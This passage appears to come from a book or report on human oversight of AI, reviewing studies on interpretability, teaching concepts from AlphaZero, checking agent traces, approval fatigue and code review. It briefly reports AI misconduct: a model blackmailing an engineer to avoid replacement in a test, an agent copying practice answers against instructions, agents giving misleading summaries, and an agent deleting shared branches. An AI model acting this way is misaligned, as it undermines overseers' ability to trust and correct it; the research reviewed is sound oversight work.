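Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce the number of descriptions by averaging the activations over a stretch of text. If one description of the same length covered 64 tokens, the whole log would take about four hours. But averaging preserves only some kinds of information. When a model had invented a fact and written about it at length, descriptions of longer stretches revealed the invention more often, until the stretch became longer than the invented passage. Descriptions revealed a word that a model was keeping secret mostly at the start of its reply, and averaging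 made that word harder to recover.

Sampling carries the same risk. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, and it sometimes wrote that the situation looked like a test. A grader's reading of the responses revealed this more often than the 50 sampled descriptions did, and even descriptions of tokens right beside such a statement didn't mention it. A person would need about 80 minutes to read 50 descriptions, but under ten to read a 3,000-token response containing the statement in plain English.

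## Explanation as teaching, in dialogue and in chess

How long an explanation takes to read depends partly on what the reader already knows. Miller's telegraph operators learned to hear whole words as single chunks. Similarly, an overseer who had learned a system's recurring ideas might be able to follow explanations that would be too much for her today.

Teaching also takes time, so it has to save at least as much time later. In the experiments on alien diets, each unfamiliar concept added roughly six seconds to the time needed to answer a question. If ten minutes of teaching made a concept familiar enough to remove that delay, the overseer would recover the time after 100 explanations that used it. A benefits officer who meets the concept in every case might recover it within days, but an investigator who examines a system only once never would.

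### Asking a model questions

A chart or a paragraph gives every reader the same explanation, but in a conversation the reader can ask for the part she is missing. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) presents an early system that explains models through conversation. It works with models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical records or loan applications.

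Users of TalkToModel could ask what the model predicted for a group of people, which inputs mattered most, what would reverse a prediction, and where the model tended to make mistakes. In one example, a user asks how often the model predicts diabetes for patients over 30, and how that would change if their body mass index rose by 10. TalkToModel replies that the model predicts diabetes for 53.2 percent of them now and 69.9 percent after the change. The user can then ask which two inputs matter more "for these people" without describing the group again.

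TalkToModel uses a language model only to translate each question into a command in a small programming language. Ordinary software then runs the command and puts the result into a prepared sentence. This keeps the language model from inventing reasons, but the translation can be wrong. On test questions about three datasets, the best translator produced exactly the right command 64 to 77 percent of the time. After a mistranslation, the user may get a true answer to a different question, and she will catch the error only if she notices that the reply describes the wrong group or the wrong change.

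Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a popular dashboard, in which users click through tabs and charts. They tested 45 healthcare workers, nearly all with no training in machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level training in it. Each participant answered ten multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model, five with each tool. One question was whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient. Participants could also say that they couldn't determine the answer.

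| | Healthcare workers, dashboard | Healthcare workers, TalkToModel | Specialists, dashboard | Specialists, TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered (%) | 74.7 | 86.2 | 73.8 | 93.9 |
| Of those, correct (%) | 66.1 | 91.8 | 62.5 | 100 |
| Correct out of all questions (%) | 49 | 79 | 46 | 94 |

(The last row multiplies the first two.)

The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard. Among healthcare workers, 82 percent found the conversation easier and 73 percent would rather use it in future. Among specialists, 85 percent found it easier, and 54 percent would rather use it in future. One specialist wrote that they would almost always rather look at the data than get an answer within seconds.

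These are large gains, but mainly in finding information. Two questions about the most important inputs for one patient accounted for almost half the mistakes with the dashboard, where users had to open the right tab, select the patient and sort a list. The study didn't test whether people could spot a wrong prediction, or what they remembered once they no longer had the tool. Users of TalkToModel also have to decide what to ask. A loan officer who asked which inputs mattered most for a refusal would probably see the postcode in the list, but if she asked only about debts, the answer would be correct and leave out the postcode.

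### A tutor that chooses what to explain

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that the model should take more of the initiative. In agentic interpretability, a language model holds an extended conversation with a user, estimates what she knows, and adapts its explanations accordingly. The aim is to help her understand the model better. They contrast this with "inspective" methods, which examine a network's internal workings.

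One of their examples is an imaginary chess tutor built on a language model. A lesson might go like this:

1. From the player's answers, the tutor infers what she understands, such as sacrifices but not slow manoeuvring.
2. It picks an idea that she couldn't master alone but could with guidance. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky called this range the zone of proximal development.
3. It gives the idea a new name, such as "super_chess_37", explains it in small steps and sets puzzles on it. The player can ask questions at any point.
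4. It quizzes her on new positions and uses her mistakes to choose what to explain next.

Named concepts slowed readers down in the alien-diet experiments, but a tutor could keep using a name until the player recognised it at once.

Kim and colleagues think it is impossible to measure a person's picture of a model directly, so they propose testing what she can do with it. Suppose a concept f assigns a value c = f(x, y) to each input x and output y. After the conversation, the user sees new cases and guesses the value, ĉ:

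score = cases in which ĉ = c ÷ all cases

For the loan officer, x could be an application and c whether the bank's model would refuse it. The score would then measure simulatability, with a conversation in place of a fixed explanation. If nobody can look up the true c, researchers can fall back on measuring performance on a real task, such as whether a chess player's rating rises. For people who want to change a model, the test is whether they can make it behave more as they want. Kim and colleagues concede that this test may show only that the model improved.

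The paper is a proposal without an experiment, and it admits several drawbacks:

- A conversation covers only part of what a model does, so it may miss important behaviour. Researchers who need a complete account would do better to study the network directly.
- The method depends on a cooperative model, and a deceptive one could mislead the user. For high-stakes safety work, Kim and colleagues think inspective methods may be a better fit.
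- Even a cooperative model often has little information about why it behaves as it does.
- The user's replies are part of the method, so every conversation is different. This makes experiments expensive and hard to repeat. Language models could play the user during development, but they don't have a person's limits on memory and reading time.

Deception matters more to an overseer than to a chess student. A tutor's accurate picture of what the overseer understands would also show which false statements she is unlikely to question. Kim and colleagues suggest that researchers could alter a model's activations while it explains itself, then check whether the explanation contradicts the effects of the change. A bank could run a simpler check by changing the postcode on some applications and seeing whether the decisions match what the tutor taught.

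### Looking for new ideas inside AlphaZero

The imaginary tutor extends a real experiment with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that they could predict many familiar chess concepts from the network's activations, although it had never been trained on human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people didn't already have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

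AlphaZero combines a network that evaluates positions with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues used both:

1. They compared two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, and kept positions in which the two disagreed about the best move. These positions were likely to involve something AlphaZero had learned late in training.
2. For each position, they took the continuation that AlphaZero preferred and several weaker ones, and recorded the network's activations along each.
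3. They searched for a list of numbers, v, that distinguished the preferred continuation from the others.

The third step solves this problem:

make |v₁| + |v₂| + … as small as possible, with v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step compared

Here z⁺ is an activation from the preferred continuation and z⁻ is one from the same point in a weaker continuation. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with z⁺ = (3, 1) and z⁻ = (1, 2). Then v = (1, 0) gives 3 and 1, which meets the condition, while v = (0, 1) gives 1 and 2, which doesn't. Keeping the sum small sets most of the numbers in v to zero, so the concept depends on only a small part of the activation. A list of zeros would also meet the condition, so the calculation has to exclude it. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

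Many of the resulting concepts were familiar or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether another program could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the teacher in fewer than 20 percent of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, as a comparison, helped much less. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.

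The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network, and extracted a set of basic patterns from each group of activations. They then tried to rebuild each concept from the two sets:

novelty = error using human patterns − error using AlphaZero patterns

They kept a concept only if this was positive no matter how many patterns they used, which removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts. About 17 in 1,000 concepts would pass both filters.

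A positive score means the concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, as AlphaZero's own network represents both. It doesn't prove that no human player has had the idea. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a concept may be closely related to known ones and be new only in how it applies to certain positions.

### Four grandmasters, before and after

The students were four of the world's best players, including Vladimir Kramnik and Dommaraju Gukesh. Each studied three or four concepts. For each concept, they first tried to find the best move in four positions. They then studied the same positions with AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated. Finally, they tried new positions involving the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts in words or told them which positions shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

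| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, which makes a later queen sacrifice work. This grandmaster solved none of the four positions for that concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

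Across the 13 concepts, scores rose for eight, stayed level for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 more correct answers per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That figure looks too small, because any set of whole-number changes that fits those results has a standard error of about 0.3 or more. The gain would still be statistically significant, but by a smaller margin. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

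The lack of a comparison group is a bigger weakness. The researchers had compared the student program's progress with progress from training on random positions, but made no such comparison for the grandmasters. Seeing a dozen surprising moves by AlphaZero may have encouraged the players to look for surprising moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, although they think top players are less susceptible because they already search for non-obvious ideas. A second group that studied unrelated AlphaZero moves would have helped settle the question.

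The players were also exceptionally skilled. They were in the top 0.004 percent of internationally ranked players, and years of practice had taught them to recognize a huge number of patterns. A benefits officer who saw four of a system's decisions might not notice what they had in common. Schut and colleagues suspected that only experts could learn the chess concepts, and said that other people may need a different kind of teaching.

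One advantage of teaching without words was that the continuations came from AlphaZero's own search, so no language model could add a false reason. But it is unclear what the grandmasters learned this way. Schut and colleagues describe one concept as using tactical ideas to exploit the opponent's weaknesses, and warn that their descriptions may not capture its full depth. An overseer who learned a pattern without words might make better decisions but be unable to justify them to a colleague or to the family whose payments she stopped.

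Matching the system's choice is also a poor goal for oversight. A chess player can assume that AlphaZero is nearly always right, but an overseer has to notice when a system is wrong. The apartment-price experiments showed that people who can predict a model well may still miss its mistakes. An earlier version of the chess paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then played a different one. The test counted this as a failure, but an overseer who knows what the system would do is right to decide otherwise when she has good reason.

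### What people can do once the AI is gone

The chess study didn't test whether the lessons lasted. Newer experiments have tested what people can do after an AI stops helping them, and the results depend on the kind of help.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some people a GPT-5 assistant for 12 fraction problems and then removed it without warning. These people solved 57 percent of three further problems, compared with 74 percent for people who had worked alone, and they skipped more. Part of the gap may have arisen because weak participants with the assistant could pass the entry requirement by copying its answers, while weak participants without it were excluded. A second experiment, which analysed 585 people, used an unaided pretest to fix this. The gap was smaller, at 71 percent compared with 77 percent,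 and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

In that second experiment, 61 percent of people with the assistant said they had mainly used it to get answers, and this group later solved 65 percent of the problems without it. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 percent, about the same as people who never had the assistant. The groups had similar pretest scores, but people chose how to use the assistant, so the comparison doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the lower scores. Asking for hints or clarifications seems to have avoided the harm, but there is no sign that it taught people anything extra.

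*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi et al., 2026) found a similar pattern with Connect Four and Othello. People solved one puzzle with a GPT-5.5 coach, which always had the best next move, and then played related puzzles alone. Those who had explained their thinking to the coach tended to play better alone (a correlation of 0.36), while those who had asked for the solution tended to play worse (−0.22). People also tended to play better alone when the coach had explained the position (0.23) and worse when it had given the next move (−0.24). Good players may simply think aloud more, so prompting everyone to do so may not produce the same benefit.

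Repeated conversations don't necessarily build skill either. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people discussed misinformation with a chatbot over four weeks. They judged claims more accurately with its help. But when they judged new claims without it later in the same sessions, their accuracy fell steadily from week to week.

The best evidence that AI help can teach comes from a cancer-diagnosis experiment, *Tool and Trainer?* (2025). People who had full AI assistance for 15 cases later diagnosed new cases alone with 87.7 percent accuracy, compared with 77.8 percent for people who never had it. Those who saw only highlighted nodules and an estimated probability of cancer reached 82.4 percent. One possible reason these results differ from those for the fraction problems is that a highlight shows learners where to look next time, whereas a finished answer lets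 them skip the working. But the tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure.

These experiments measured how well people did a task themselves. To test whether explanations make people better overseers, researchers could ask them to predict a system's decisions and find its errors several weeks after the lessons, without explanations. Scores from their everyday work with the tool would be a poor substitute. In the logic-puzzle study *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people's performance with AI help overestimated how well they later did alone.

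## Following what a computer-using agent did

Most people in the experiments so far judged one prediction, claim or solution at a time. Someone who hands a task to a computer-using agent has much more to check. The agent may visit dozens of web pages, fill in forms and run programs before it reports back, and the overseer is usually doing something else in the meantime.

### What a trace contains

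Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied this problem with Magentic-UI, a research agent from Microsoft that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Its trace includes:

- a plan that divides the task into steps,
- a line of text for each action, such as a click, and the reason for it,
- summaries of groups of actions,
- screenshots of the browser, which open from the matching lines of text, and
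- a final answer with a short account of how the agent reached it.

Magentic-UI also asks for approval before it does anything irreversible, but a person who approves a payment may not know whether the twenty steps before it were correct.

Most steps in an agent's trace don't help a person check the answer. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) reviewed 96 runs by web agents and marked the steps a person would need to verify the result. The runs averaged 12.3 steps, of which 3.1 were needed. The others were mostly scrolling, loading pages and failed attempts.

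Mistakes also tend to happen long before they show. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents and found that the median error occurred 18 percent of the way through. In one trace, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for a file location. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Those reports look sensible to anyone who missed the two earlier mistakes.

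In 72 percent of the failed runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure, so an attentive reader might have caught it. However, a language model made these annotations, and it often placed the error earlier than the step human annotators had marked as decisive, so the figure is approximate.

Many people read only the agent's closing summary. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared such summaries with the logs of 5,851 coding sessions and found that the summaries mentioned about one action in eleven. Leaving actions out is reasonable, since readers don't want a list of every file the agent opened. A more worrying finding is that the further the work departed from the agent's original plan, the more closely the summary resembled that plan. The researchers could not determine how many claims in the summaries were false,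 because the model they used to check the claims was far more lenient than a human reader.

### What people missed

In their first study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI for three tasks at once. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser or start again. Among completed attempts, the result was wrong in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten lists of tuna appetisers from a recipe site, and ten of 12 calculations of what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

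The aquarium errors were easy to overlook. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price, and only two participants noticed. In the pizza task, one participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

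Some people had doubts but didn't act on them. One person saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and thought this defeated the point of the task, but decided to trust the result anyway.

### Three ways to shorten a trace

Participants complained that the traces were long and repetitive, so the researchers made three shorter displays by hand:

- **Flowchart:** boxes and arrows for the main actions.
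- **Citation:** a paragraph that justifies the answer, with phrases that open the relevant screenshots.
- **Specification:** a checklist of what the answer must satisfy, followed by the assumptions the agent made along the way.

Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, then judged whether the results of finished runs were correct. Each display came with three runs, two of which had given a wrong answer. The full trace was always available too.

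| Display | Correct judgements when the agent was wrong | Correct judgements when the agent was right | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy, because a search with one wrong filter has the same boxes and arrows as a search with the right one. The specification separates the answer from the process, which some participants found confusing. They went back to the full trace more often with the specification than with the other displays, which probably accounts for some of the extra time.

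The comparison is only exploratory. Each display had its own tasks, so the specification may simply have had the easier errors.

### A booking for the wrong date

An invented example shows what these displays can reveal. On Monday 5 October 2026, a woman asks an agent to book two tickets, for at most $120 in total, on a train to Boston that leaves after 4 p.m. "next Friday". She means 16 October, but the agent books 9 October.

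The **full trace** has 60 steps, including these:

- Step 3: notes that the user wants to travel next Friday, 9 October.
- Step 11: selects 9 October in the calendar.
- Steps 12 to 59: closes a pop-up, sets the number of passengers, compares six trains, reloads a payment page and pays.
- Step 60: reaches a confirmation page for Friday 9 October, 5:10 p.m., $104.

The **summary** reads: "I booked two tickets to Boston for next Friday at 5:10 p.m. They cost $104, which is within your budget."

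The **list of requirements and assumptions** reads:

- Leaves after 4 p.m.: met. Evidence: confirmation page, 5:10 p.m.
- Costs at most $120: met. Evidence: confirmation page, $104.
- Assumption: "next Friday" means 9 October, though it could mean 16 October. Evidence: calendar screenshot.

The trace contains everything she needs, but she would have to notice a line that looks like the others. The summary repeats her words, so she will assume it means 16 October. The mistake is stated in the third line of the list, where she can catch it without already suspecting the date.

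Now suppose the agent understood her correctly and selected 16 October, but the website reset the date to 9 October when the agent changed the number of passengers. The agent didn't detect this, and everything it writes still gives the date as 16 October.

| What she reads | Agent misunderstood "next Friday" | Website changed the date |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | The text gives the wrong date | Only the later screenshots give the wrong date |
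| Summary | Repeats "next Friday", so the error doesn't show | States 16 October, which is false |
| List of assumptions with evidence | States the wrong date openly | States 16 October; only the linked confirmation page contradicts it |

A list of assumptions is good for catching an agent's misunderstandings, because they appear in the agent's own account, but it is much less useful for catching slips the agent never noticed. To catch those, the display has to take the date from the confirmation page itself. Even a one-line summary would expose both mistakes if software copied the date from that page.

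### Faster and more confident

For their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues kept the full trace and added a specification that listed the requirements and, below them, the assumptions. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if something contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant line of the trace and to a screenshot with the evidence highlighted. Another link opened the live website.

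Twelve new participants each checked four runs with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. The agent, now running on GPT-5, had given a wrong answer in half of these runs. Participants had about five minutes per run and could search the web themselves. They said whether the result was correct, then rated their confidence in that judgement from 1 to 7.

| | Ordinary trace | Redesigned interface |
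|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Seconds taken when people found an error | 271 | 230 |
| Confidence when they found an error | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when they missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when they rightly accepted an answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The researchers express the differences as Hedges' g, which compares the gap between two averages with the usual spread of individual results:

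g = J × (new average − old average) ÷ s

Here s is the typical distance of individual results from their average (the pooled standard deviation), and J is a small correction for small samples. For the time taken to find an error, s is about 62 seconds and J about 0.97, so g = 0.97 × (230 − 271) ÷ 62, or roughly −0.65. If the times follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen time from the redesigned interface has about a two-in-three chance of being shorter than one from the ordinary trace.

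Among people who missed an error, those using the redesigned interface and those using the ordinary trace differed in confidence by g = 0.85, which is a large effect by convention. They were asked how confident they were in their own judgement, but because they had just said the agent's answer was correct, this amounts to confidence in the agent's result.

The paper's percentages and averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 errors with each interface. The small rise in accuracy came entirely from a drop in false alarms from two to none.

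With the ordinary trace, people were much less confident when they wrongly accepted an answer (3.64) than when they rightly accepted one (5.05). An organisation could have used their confidence to decide which approvals to check again. With the redesigned interface, the two figures were nearly the same, so confidence would be less useful for this.

The ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand from the agent's own account, so any requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green tick. In the train example, the website's change of date would have produced such a tick. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

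HANSEL, Zhang and colleagues' tool, takes evidence from the websites instead. It reopens the pages the agent relied on, with the same filters and search terms, and highlights what to look at. In a test with 14 people, those who reached the right answer took 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 with an ordinary list of links and steps. Average confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. When the agent was wrong, people corrected it in 68 percent of cases with HANSEL and 61 percent without, a difference of two cases out of 28. Some participants checked only that the agent had taken the expected steps, not whether it had taken them correctly.

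### Finding a fact and judging the agent

Other tools have produced clearer gains in accuracy, but on easier questions. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) compared their display with the standard dashboard for Hermes, an open-source agent. Eight people answered questions about agents that had spent 19 to 40 minutes training an image classifier or improving a prompt. They got 93 percent right with AgentGUI, taking 90 seconds per question, and 80 percent right with the dashboard, taking 145 seconds.

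People using AgentGUI were faster than dashboard users on all five types of question. They saved the most time on questions about the files the agent had produced (74 seconds) and how it had spent its time (59 seconds). The time savings on questions about its overall activity, commands and technical problems were not individually statistically significant. AgentGUI has a chart of time spent and a tab for files, whereas dashboard users had to work out durations from the times on individual messages.

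These results show that a good layout helps people find facts when a quiz tells them where to look. An overseer also has to decide which facts to look for and whether what the agent did is acceptable. One agent in the study had copied answers to the practice questions into its prompt, against its instructions. It scored 100 percent on those questions and 42 percent on the real test. Someone could correctly report which files this agent wrote and how long it took without realising that it had cheated. Zhao and colleagues didn't report whether participants noticed.

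In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing judgement. They gave 20 people ten excerpts from coding agents' traces, each with a multiple-choice question about what the agent had done, where an error lay or what had caused it. With a diagram of the steps, participants got 95 percent right, compared with 76 percent with the ordinary log, and took less than half as long. But asking where an error lay told participants that there was one, which the woman with the train tickets would have to find out for herself.

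People may not see what a decisive fact means even when it is in front of them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants worked with a coding agent whose program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Some participants produced evidence that exposed the mistake but still did not address it.

### What samples this small can support

A study with eight people can detect a large effect if nearly everyone shows it. Each participant in the AgentGUI study used both displays, so differences in reading speed between people largely cancel out. Zhao and colleagues calculated how often chance would produce an average difference at least as large as the one observed. With eight people, there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign a plus or minus to the individual differences, so the lowest possible p-value is 2 ÷ 256, or 0.008. The p-value for questions about how the agent spent its time was that minimum,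 so all eight people answered them faster with the same display.

The gain in accuracy is less certain because one participant scored only 50 percent with the dashboard. Without that session, the dashboard's average would have been about 84 percent.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge that their last study had low statistical power. The 95 percent interval for the time saved in finding errors runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so it includes both a very large saving and no saving. The interval for confidence after missed errors runs from 0.01 to 1.88, which barely excludes zero. That interval was also calculated as if 22 different people had made the 22 judgements, when there were only 12 participants. HANSEL's similar rise in confidence makes the result more believable, but the result still needs a larger test.

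The participants were also unusual. They worked for a technology company, had used agents before, and knew they were supposed to look for errors, which appeared in half the runs. People who use a reliable agent every day would probably check less carefully.

The studies can't settle whether better displays help people catch more errors. Suppose a new interface raised the share of errors caught from 55 to 70 percent, a worthwhile improvement. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 160 judgements of wrong answers per interface to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 24, with each person judging two wrong answers per interface. At that rate, a study would need about 80 people.

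## Keeping attention through repeated approvals and code reviews

Unlike participants in the trace studies, a programmer who works with a coding agent every day may approve dozens of harmless actions between the agent's mistakes, while trying to get her own work done. She gets two kinds of short explanation: a prompt that shows a command before the agent runs it, and a comment in which an AI reviewer points out a possible bug.

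### Approving one command after another

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked for users' approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reported that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 percent. The company attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people who approve many prompts in a row stop paying close attention to them.

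The approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were inattentive, because if 97 percent of commands were harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97 percent of them. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

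The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. They stopped about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This decline explains few of the misses, because most testers were letting dangerous commands through from the start. If they had stayed as alert as they were early on, they would have stopped about 179 commands, only 36 more than they did.

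Some testers may have read the command and not minded, since they were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose. People in the maze experiments checked more carefully when they had more at stake. The decline could also have another cause. Anthropic doesn't report randomizing whether the dangerous prompt came early or late, so the people who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start. It also doesn't report how many safe commands the testers rejected.

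Anthropic has an interest in people scoring low. In its August article, it announced that software will take over most approvals by default and reported that this software blocked 89 percent of the same commands. It also says that customers who use the software complete more work. Anthropic chose the test and published a summary without the full data. But it conceded in March that the software did not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems, and in August it still recommended such review for high-stakes changes. The testers' 13.6 percent is best read as a measure of hurried approval in a low-stakes setting. A careful engineer working on her own company's database would probably do better, though nobody has measured by how much.

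Many users avoid the prompts. By Anthropic's count, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that in 80 of 290 user reports about agents and files, the user had let the agent act without asking, when the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

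*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust in the agent. Approving fewer actions manually doesn't always mean less oversight. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users switched on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have stopped reviewing every step and started watching for signs of trouble. The data don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

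### Is a plan easier to judge than a command?

Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3 percent of its individual permission requests.

A plan seems easier to judge than a command because it describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to achieve, while a command shows only what the agent will type next. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys approval displays and ranks abstract plans and previews of file changes as the most informative. It ranks a raw command on a single line, the most common kind of prompt, among the least informative. A request to run the short command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that whoever approves it also approves any code inside that script. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of that paper's 290 reports.

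However, the gap between 39 and 3 percent could arise even if people paid equal attention to both. Suppose a user objects to 3 percent of individual actions, and a plan covers 16 of them. If the objections are independent, the chance that she objects to at least one is

1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39

so she would reject 39 percent of plans simply because each contains more to disagree with.

Rejecting a plan also means something different from rejecting a command. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025. Many drafted plans with the agent over several rounds, asking why it proposed two classes or arranged the folders in a certain way. Rejecting a plan during this process may just mean "try it another way", whereas rejecting a command interrupts work in progress. Plans also tend to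 arrive before the work starts, when the user is still thinking about the task, and people who ask for plans may already be more careful.

A fair test would show some people a dangerous step in a plan and others the same step in a permission prompt, then count how many dangerous steps each group caught and how many harmless steps each group rejected. Anthropic's experiment put dangerous steps only in permission prompts.

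Even if plans won that test, they would have a weakness that commands don't, because an agent may not follow its plan. Several developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated the plan as a faithful account of the agent's work and checked it instead of the code. One of Anthropic's incidents shows how this could go wrong. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of a project. The agent found matching branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine. A plan that read "delete old branches" would have matched her request, and only the command showed that the agent would delete them from the shared server.

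An agent could sensibly ask people to approve its plan, then interrupt them only for commands that go beyond the plan or that they couldn't undo. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing in the prompt whether the user could recover from the action. But its participants described agents that stayed within their permissions and still did more than anyone had asked. When a user refuses a request, an agent typically looks for another way to get the same result, even though the user may have objected to the result itself. The agent would learn more from a refusal with a reason, such as "don't touch the server", than from a click on "deny".

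### What programmers check afterwards

The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study set limits beforehand, agreed on a plan, and reviewed the result, but rarely watched an agent while it worked. They found the review hard because they hadn't written the code. One developer spent a long time trying to change a font size. After each fix, the developers had to reread everything in case the agent had altered other parts.

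So the developers took shortcuts. Besides relying on the plan, they skimmed the code for anything odd, took passing tests as proof that it worked, and trusted the agent when they didn't know enough to judge. One released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing lines that "looked legit". Others were stricter, and one read and approved every line of important software. Twelve of the 17 worked at the researchers' company, and they mostly gave their agents small tasks, so developers elsewhere may work differently.

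*Looks Fine to Me* shows that passing tests can give people false confidence in an agent's code. Its 36 participants each completed six programming tasks with an agent. In two, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't detect. Participants were warned in the instructions that those tests covered only basic functions. They fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

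Most of the reviewers had done some checking of their own, but in 23 cases the checks were generic, such as running the example they already had or telling the agent to check its work. Such checks take time and make the reviewer feel diligent, but they would have given the same result with or without the defect.

A visible failure made people more alert, though perhaps only briefly. When a hidden defect came right after a task in which the tests had failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one trouble-free task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so the comparison is only suggestive. It is consistent with the approval data, however, since a programmer who has just approved a long series of safe commands has not seen a recent failure.

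Telling people how they did may help more. After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions were wrong. They fixed 51 percent of hidden defects in the second half, up from 28 percent in the first. They ran extra checks about as often as before, but more of them recognised the defect when they came across it. Practice with the tasks could explain part of the improvement.

### CriticGPT and the price of a longer list

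An AI reviewer can direct a programmer's attention to particular lines, so that she has less to read. OpenAI described an early version, CriticGPT, in 2024. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family to comment on short programs by ChatGPT:

1. Contractors edited the programs to insert subtle bugs and wrote down what was wrong.
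2. Models wrote several critiques of each program, and the contractors ranked them.
3. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings and used it to train CriticGPT, as in ordinary RLHF.

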